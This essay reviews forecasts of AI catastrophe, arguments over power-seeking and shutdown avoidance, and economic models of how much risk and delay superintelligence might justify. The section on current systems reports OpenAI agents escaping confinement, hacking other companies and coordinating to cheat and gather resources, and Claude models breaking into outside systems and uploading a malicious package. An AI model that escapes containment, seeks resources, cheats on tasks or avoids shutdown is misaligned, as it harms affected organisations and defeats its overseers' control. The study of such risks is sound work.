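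The Forecasting Research Institute relies on smaller panels that include superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Its latest results, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, date from May and June 2026 and cover AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In a separate study, the institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed about the danger.

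Individuals and small groups have given higher figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for an AI takeover by 2100. The AI Futures Project gave 75% if the takeoff (the stretch from automated AI research to superintelligence) proceeds at full speed, and at least one model of slower development uses that figure as an input. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain, as their book's title indicates, and they maintain that view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), written with Duncan Sabien.

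| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | Median 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The original question, within 100 years | Median 5% |
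| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 people in two opposed camps | AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptical) |
| Samotsvety | Forecasting group | AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | Its own forecasters | AI takeover, given a full-speed takeoff | 75% |
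| Snoswell and colleagues | Hinton | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues | Themselves | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence | Near certainty |

### Why the numbers are not comparable

In the institute's 2026 survey, an AI-designed plague that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe even if humanity recovered fully, but an AI takeover that left most people alive would not. Experts in the survey gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

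Many estimates are also conditional. The institute's experts gave a figure five times as high for rapid progress, defined as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, as for slow progress. The 75% figure applies if nobody slows down. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under Plan A, an international agreement with mutual inspection. To get an overall probability, the AI Futures Project would have to weight both figures by how likely each future is, and it gives Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance.

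The estimates also depend on the period they cover. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's lower figure of 10% in 30 years would be about 0.35% a year. The expert panel's 10% by 2100 would be about 0.14% a year, less than half as much.

Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey to the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, suggests that the researchers' survey may have a similar bias towards alarm. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but they acknowledge that AI researchers are not trained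 forecasters. In a 2022 study they cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

Ignorance could bias answers the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas. Even well-known researchers disagree widely, and the paper's examples range from Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero to Roman Yampolskiy's of 99%.

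Wording affects answers even within one survey. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median probability was 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way. The second category includes the first, so it cannot be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

Summary statistics can also mislead. The researchers' median on the broader question was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. A policymaker who wanted to give every respondent's view equal weight would use the mean. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets the catastrophic risk of racing at 15%, partly because 38–51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster. That range is a share of researchers, not a probability of disaster, so the 15% may be a reasonable assumption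 but is not a survey result.

Some surveys measure both how likely respondents think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), with support from the Future of Life Institute. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI was at least as high as the most they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. That group would include someone who expected a 1% risk but would accept only 0.5%, but not someone who expected a 20% risk and would accept 30%.

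Averaging the table's estimates into one number would therefore be a mistake. Most of these people think the danger is too large to ignore, but their estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty. Governments may have to choose a policy without agreed probabilities.

### The case against power-seeking

In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad disputes the fourth of Carlsmith's steps and part of the third. Both steps rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and will therefore seek it. Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals. But he also finds money useful and would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone who infers an existential catastrophe from the usefulness of power must also show that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it to the point of permanently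 disempowering humanity.

One argument for that claim starts from failures in training. Researchers rewarded an agent for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people want much better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model may answer correctly in conversation and still act badly during a long task.

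Turner and colleagues (2021) offer a mathematical argument. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward it gets in *s* itself, γ sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. They prove that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. Being switched off leaves no further options. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of five states with different rewards, and one of those states is "off". A random shuffle puts the highest reward on "off" only one time in five, so most such agents would avoid being switched off.

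Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown is very different from seeking to rule the world. Second, the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. If the modeller replaces "off" with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there and stay. Third, training does not shuffle rewards at random. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour crime, but that is no reason to expect that person to commit crimes.

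The last objection is the most convincing, and it greatly weakens the theorem as evidence about real AI. Thorstad has shown that two leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false or improbable. He also asks for more than Carlsmith's fourth step, which requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. Even if no AI ever sought power for itself, people could still use AI to carry out attacks or seize power.

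### What current systems show

According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their confines in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and in July started hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found it was worse than the first announcements had implied.

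In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI progress has sped up drastically since about that summer. Downes (2026), commenting on the essay, quotes Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt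 at concealment in these four cases, which do not include one that UK government testers reported.

Anthropic's four cases fit Barak's account fairly well, since the models were pursuing their assigned task and not a secret goal. The OpenAI agents come closer to instrumental convergence, because they gathered resources that helped with their tasks. Gathering resources is still far from trying to disempower humanity, which is what Thorstad wants his opponents to show is likely. However, the incidents count against his reliance on models' moral understanding, since it did not stop the models from crossing serious boundaries.

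In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

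If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that is less reassuring with each more capable model. The incidents show that trained models can do serious things their developers did not intend, and that ordinary mistakes can defeat containment. We can't infer from them what a superintelligence would want. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases is also a poor guide to how a more capable system would behave, because it could hide its actions better. Barak thinks that with enough investment, misalignment could shrink as models improve, and these incidents don't rule that out. But METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so developers would need better tests before anyone could rely on a similar judgment about a much more capable system.

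## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits could justify

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still ask how much risk AI's benefits would justify. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still the better choice in a given model. The best-known calculations come from Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the journal version of his 2023 working paper. He built two simple models to find out which assumptions matter most, not to settle whether to shut AI down. Across the assumptions he tries, the cutoff ranges from under 1% to 99%.

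### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler model, society turns on an advanced AI and chooses how many years, T, to leave it running. Consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a hazard δ of human extinction. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that consumption then stays constant for ever. Expected welfare is proportional to

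e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is utility, the benefit a person gets from a year of life at consumption c. Being dead has a utility of zero.

One more year of AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of losing everything. The extra year is worth it as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

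The term u′(c) is marginal utility, the benefit from one more dollar. Dividing u(c) by it converts a year of life into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses those dollars in years of consumption. Society should turn the AI off once v(c) reaches g/δ.

For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Average annual consumption is about $40,000, so v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth at a hazard of 1% a year, the ratio of growth to hazard, g/δ, is 10, and the AI is worth running until v(c) rises to 10.

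The level of consumption at which that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1 (log utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the utility of an extra dollar, and every doubling adds the same amount to total utility. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the utility of an extra dollar to a quarter, and total utility has a ceiling. With today's consumption set to 1, Jones's figures for γ = 2 give u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so an average American is at 6 and the ceiling is 7.

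In both cases v(c) rises with income, because richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that this will lead an increasingly wealthy society to "pivot to safety", and finds that rising health spending is consistent with that.

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, Jones gets these results:

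| Curvature γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A one-in-three chance of killing everyone looks reckless, and the expected gain is surprisingly small even by the model's own measure. Under log utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises a person's utility from 6 to 10. Multiplying 10 by the two-thirds chance of survival gives 6.7, so the gamble raises expected utility by about 12%.

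If the hazard is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is a hazard of about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6). Jones made up both hazards for illustration, and nobody can yet measure the danger of superintelligence finely enough to tell 1% from 2%. So under log utility, a government cannot use the model to decide whether to run AI for 40 years or not at all.

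### A single gamble

In Jones's richer model, society decides once whether to adopt AI permanently. Adoption kills everyone immediately with probability δ, rather than adding a yearly hazard. If people survive, consumption grows faster for ever, and AI may also lower mortality.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year after allowing for births. For γ = 2, total welfare is

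7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g)

where r is that discount rate, m is mortality and g is growth. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were already at the ceiling of 7. The second subtracts what they lose by being below it, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. The three main cases are:

- **No AI:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- **AI with 10% growth:** 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7
- **AI with 10% growth and half the mortality:** 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458

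At the cutoff, the gamble is worth exactly as much as doing without AI. For faster growth alone, (1 − δ) × 341.7 = 325, so δ is 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, (1 − δ) × 458 = 325, and δ is 29%. Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ and for infinite consumption:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
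|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The median (5%) and mean (16%) estimates in the large survey of AI researchers are both above the γ = 2 cutoff for wealth alone and well below the cutoff for wealth with longer lives. Someone who trusts the survey could therefore use this model to argue for going ahead or for stopping, depending on what they expect AI to do for health.

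The right value of γ is also uncertain. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values from 0.7 to 2 to cover the empirical estimates, and note that most estimates for individuals are above 1. At γ = 1.5, which Jones does not tabulate, his formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for growth alone and 34% with halved mortality. The almost-log row probably overstates how much risk a typical person would accept, but the row for γ = 2 may understate it somewhat.

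Growiec and Prettner get a far lower cutoff at γ = 1.5. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, it is 0.28% (their text gives 0.0028%, mistakenly adding a percent sign to the 0.0028 in their table). The difference comes mostly from how they calibrate utility. They set it to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. People would then already have more than 99% of the utility that any level of consumption could give them, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. That is far more than Americans' spending on safety implies, so the 0.28% deserves little weight.

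### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

If γ is 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the utility that consumption can provide. Infinite consumption could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would supply about half of that anyway, once future years are discounted. So replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

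Longer life has no such ceiling, because each additional year is worth about as much as the one before. Jones describes mortality gains as "in the same units" as existential risk. With a 1% discount rate and 1% mortality, a person can expect the equivalent of 50 undiscounted years (1/0.02). Halving mortality raises that to about 67 years (1/0.015). For that one-third gain, a person could accept a one-in-four chance of losing all their remaining life and break even.

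Nearly all of the 29% cutoff therefore comes from health. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be 26%. Smaller medical gains also raise the cutoff. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths and raised growth to 10%, the cutoff would be just under 10%, about twice the figure for growth alone. So the case for accepting a large risk depends on treatments that greatly extend life.

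The ceiling on the value of wealth may be too low. The economist Philip Trammell points out that a person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not buy modern medicine or electronics. If AI keeps inventing things worth having, the ceiling will rise, and wealth will justify more risk than the figures in Jones's table.

### Discounting and future people

If AI brings only wealth, lower discounting favours caution because it gives more weight to the distant future. When Jones uses a discount rate of −0.45% after accounting for births, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2. The cutoff approaches zero as the total discount rate, including mortality, approaches zero, because the gain is limited while extinction would destroy an almost unlimited future.

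If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Mortality works like a discount rate in the formula, and halving it cuts the total discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. But this result depends heavily on the birth rate staying the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

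The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that an AI able to double lifespans would surely change the birth rate too. If population growth rose from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff would be 52% for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, but only 8% if additional people count for much less. Harsimony also warns that a society that keeps taking such gambles will eventually lose one. Five gambles with a 29% risk each would leave an 18% chance of survival.

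The 29% figure does not depend on counting extra people. A person who cared only about their own life, and discounted it by 1% a year, would reach it by the same calculation. The 91% figure is much less robust, and it would be a mistake to cite it as what concern for future generations requires.

Ordinary discount rates also lead to conclusions that few people who care about later generations would accept. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that makes everyone richer and then certainly kills them all at a known date. At a 3% discount rate, with 30% growth and γ = 1.5, their planner would accept this as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over.

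### Late benefits, safer tools and existing dangers

In both of Jones's models the benefits begin at once, but his more recent work makes that doubtful. According to Princeton's summary of his work with Chris Tonetti, AI may deliver explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the slow tasks that hold back growth may not hold back the danger. A bad actor could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

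Delay greatly weakens the case for risking catastrophe to get faster economic growth. If people face the danger at launch but growth rises from 2% to 10% only 20 years later, the γ = 2 cutoff falls from 4.9% to about 2.3%. With a 75-year delay, it falls to about 0.25%. Delay weakens the case less when the benefits include longer life. If growth and longer life both arrived 20 years late, the cutoff would still be 21%.

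Comparing superintelligence with a world without AI also overstates its benefits, because only what it adds to specialised tools, current models and trial reform should count. If those safer means achieved half of the fall in mortality, the cutoff for superintelligence would drop from 29% to about 18%.

The cutoffs could instead be too low, because Jones assumes that a society without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which stopping technological progress is completely safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further progress can reduce the total risk by producing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to want to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

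Even a small existing danger can raise the cutoff if AI would remove it. Suppose humanity without advanced AI faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, and a successful AI would eliminate that risk. With γ = 2 and growth as the only other benefit, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. If AI left the danger in place, the cutoff would hardly change. The objection therefore has force only if superintelligence would protect people from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats. Superintelligence might also make some of these threats worse.

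### Extinction and separate deaths

Many people disagree with Jones that a risk of extinction is equivalent to the same expected number of separate deaths. One reason, according to Growiec and Prettner, is that humanity can recover from separate deaths because survivors have children, whereas extinction leaves no survivors. They cite an argument that evolution should therefore have made people more averse to risks that everyone shares than to equal risks that each person faces separately.

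An evolutionary origin explains the instinct but doesn't justify it. A better reason for it is that extinction also destroys what people value beyond their own lives, such as their families, their cultures and the chance that others will continue their work. Jones's models already include part of this loss because they count people born later, though at a discount.

If extinction were twice as great a loss as Jones assumes, the γ = 2 cutoffs would fall from 4.9% to 2.5% for growth alone, and from 29% to 17% with halved mortality. If it were ten times as great, they would fall to 0.5% and 3.9%. Anyone who gives extinction that much extra weight should reject nearly all the gambles in Jones's table, including those that double the human lifespan.

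### Rich people, poor people and consent

A single cutoff for society doesn't reflect the large differences between people. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggests that poor countries might accept more risk from AI than the United States would, since extra income is worth more to poor people. With γ = 2 and only the benefits of growth counted, his formula gives a cutoff of 10% for someone who consumes half as much as the average American and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average.

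However, the formula does not work for the world's poorest people. It gives negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which falsely implies that they would be better off dead. The direction of the effect is still believable, provided that the growth reaches poor people. An AI that enriched only its owners would expose everyone else to the same risk without benefiting them.

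The people who decide may also tolerate more risk than the public. Jones suggests that this may be true of AI entrepreneurs. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to decide, and think that these people's public statements and careers suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. Competition may push them to accept even more risk. A developer with almost-log preferences who expected only faster growth from AI would find a 20% risk acceptable, which is four times the cutoff for a public with γ = 2.

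Nobody has asked the public to consent to such a gamble. What people would accept in exchange for a risk to themselves does not give a company the right to impose a similar risk on everyone else. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of people have signed a petition for a ban that would be lifted only with public support.

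Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single objector could block almost any technology. People who will die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. A vote seems fairer, but it would not necessarily favour caution. Most people consume less than the average American, and if Jones is right about poverty and risk, many of them might reasonably vote to go ahead sooner.

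### Letting safety improve first

In Jones's single gamble, the only choices are to launch AI now or never, so a risk below the cutoff shows only that launching now is better than never launching. Suppose growth is the only benefit, γ is 2 and the risk is 4%. Launching now gives expected welfare of 328, slightly more than the 325 without AI. But if ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 1%, waiting would give 333. Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply from then on.

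*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) makes Jones's model of how long to run AI more realistic. ("EAs" are effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good.) Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI is off, whereas Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and also spreads the danger over time. With almost-log utility and a 1% hazard, these changes reduce the best running time from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In another case, society should no longer turn the AI on at all. Most of the other results change little.

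Houlden also models a pause before society turns the AI on. In his main example, AI brings 30% growth at a hazard of 1% a year, and a six-month pause lowers the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if utility has relatively little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When the pause doesn't help, it lowers that value by around 0.4% because people get the benefits later.

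Houlden also let the length of the pause vary, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The best pause was 5 years in one case, which cut the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which cut it to 0.27%. In his table, no pause was worthwhile in the cases with more curvature. That would be awkward for advocates of caution, because the people most averse to risk would see no point in waiting for it to fall.

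That result was at least partly a mistake. In August 2025, Houlden disclosed that his code had found local optima, choices better than nearby ones, instead of the best choice overall. Such a search can stop at zero if a short pause lowers welfare, even when a much longer one would raise it. His corrected code found worthwhile pauses in further cases, but he left the original table in the post, so its zeros are unreliable. The six-month results come from a separate calculation. For all of his pauses, he also assumes that the hazard falls while society waits, which he cautions is unlikely unless people invest in safety work at the same time.

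## When to launch: the cost of waiting against the gain in safety

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give the people now alive the longest and best lives. The answer depends mostly on how fast people die while they wait and how fast safety work reduces the danger. Jones's cutoffs, by contrast, come from comparing launching now with never launching, and Houlden's pauses apply to an AI whose main benefit is faster growth.

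### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient's small daily risk of dying adds up, so they might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play that game stays alive, while nearly everyone alive today will die within decades if medicine advances only slowly.

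The comparison works well for timing but poorly for who bears the risk, because a patient gambles only with their own life. Bostrom also leaves out later generations because he takes a person-affecting view throughout the paper. He treats the launch as a single event, although he thinks real deployment might be gradual.

### Launch now or never

His simplest sum compares two life expectancies. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

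(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The risk cutoff is therefore 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the comparison would be 60 years against 40, and the cutoff would fall to 33%. Doubling the quality of life after launch would raise the 33% cutoff to 67%, but the 97% cutoff only to 98.6%.

The higher figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in his later models, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the present 40 are worth about 18, so the cutoff is 44%. In the forum discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk was acceptable.

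### The waiting rule

Choosing a date is harder, because the risk may fall while people wait. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the current risk of a fatal launch, and k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Waiting a little longer has three effects, each measured here in years of life per person for each year of waiting:

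- People live through the wait, which is a gain of 1.
- The launch becomes safer by kp, and surviving it is worth 1/m1 years, so the gain is kp/m1.
- A share m0 of people die before the launch, and each loses (1 − p)/m1 expected years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss:

1 + kp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (m0 − m1)/(k + m0)

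People should therefore wait to launch until the risk has fallen to the value on the right. If k is 0.1, that value is about 19%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.5 years to reach it.

Appendix A of Bostrom's paper contains the same rule, solved for the launch date t, where p0 is the starting risk:

t = (1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)]

His table gives 9.4 years because he defines 10% progress as risk falling by exactly one tenth each year, which makes k slightly larger than 0.1. Launching immediately at 50% risk would give people 700 more years of life on average. Waiting 9.4 years would raise that average to about 910, even though a fifth of them would die during the wait.

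| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a commenter pointed out that his formula gives 31.4.) The risk soon falls far enough to launch when safety work is very fast, but when the work is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the starting risk is extreme.

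These waits are probably too short, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's approach. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion, more than three times the actual number. That rate gives the right average lifetime but puts too many deaths in the early years. With the actual rate of about 0.77%, people should wait until the risk falls to 6%, which takes about 20 years if it starts at 50%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of today's population would rise as people aged.

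### Counting everyone who might ever live

On an impersonal view, people who might exist later also count, so ordinary deaths during the wait matter much less than the chance that humanity dies out before it can launch superintelligence. According to Bostrom's summary of Binder's 2021 model of this choice, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard of extinction.

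If h is that hazard and safety means the probability that a launch succeeds, the condition is kp/(1 − p) = h, or

p = h/(k + h)

This is Bostrom's rule with the extinction hazard in place of the death rate, assuming that a successful launch eliminates the hazard. If the extinction hazard h is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the risk is just under 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 38 years, four times as long as in Bostrom's model. If h were 1% a year, the wait would be about 17 years.

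Concern for future generations therefore supports a much longer delay, but it supports an endless one only if the world without superintelligence is perfectly safe. Binder's condition makes the estimate of h very important, and people disagree about the danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics nearly as much as about AI.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom adds three considerations to the person-affecting model, one after another. The table gives the effect of each when the risk falls by 10% a year.

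| Model | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting future years lengthens the best wait because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, while the years people could lose soon keep most of their value. It shortens the wait if life after launch would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. With a 50% initial risk of catastrophe and no change in quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after launch would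 be twice as good, the same increase shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7.

The prospect of a better life after launch strengthens the case for launching soon, but only up to a point, because it also makes surviving the launch more important. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, waiting would be worthwhile at any launch risk above about 34%, however good that life was.

Risk aversion here means that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. But the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics is mild. Someone with those preferences would accept the coin flip if winning multiplied their remaining life by about two and a half, after discounting. Many people would surely want more than that.

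When safety work is slow, the results depend far more on the assumed discount rate and quality of life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the four models give waits of 0, 29, 0 and 4.4 years.

### Priority to the worst-off

The best date also differs greatly between people. At a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, the waiting rule gives a wait of about four months for someone who expects ten more years of life, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects 60. Even this understates the difference, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes for after a launch, and so would lose no years of life to waiting until they began to age.

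Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this weighting makes the best launch date earlier, since old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want an early launch. The younger populations of poor countries do not reverse this conclusion, because people there still have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries. He does not calculate how much earlier the date should be.

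Giving priority to the people with the strongest claim could also favour delay. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. Young people would then have the strongest claim, because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70, and the best wait would be much longer.

Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age looks unattractive today because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether someone who has had 80 years has as strong a claim to more as someone who has had 20.

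### Why a late pause might achieve most

Bostrom expects the risk to fall unevenly, not at the steady rate assumed so far. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop theory. Once they have one, and before anyone deploys it widely, they can study it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up safety research. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

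The table shows one of his sets of assumptions. Its last column applies the waiting rule to each stage, assuming a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and no risk aversion.

| Time since the system became available | Yearly fall in risk | Keep waiting while the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 3% |
| Next year | 25% | 12% |
| Next five years | 10% | 25% |
| After that | 2% | 53% |

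Suppose the risk is 50% today and the system arrives in five years, after safety work has cut the risk by 10% a year. The risk on arrival is about 30%. During a pause before launch, it falls to 21% after 3.6 months and to 15% after another year. That is low enough to launch once safety progress slows to 10% a year, so the best pause is 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if today's risk is 20%, and four and a half years if it is 95%.

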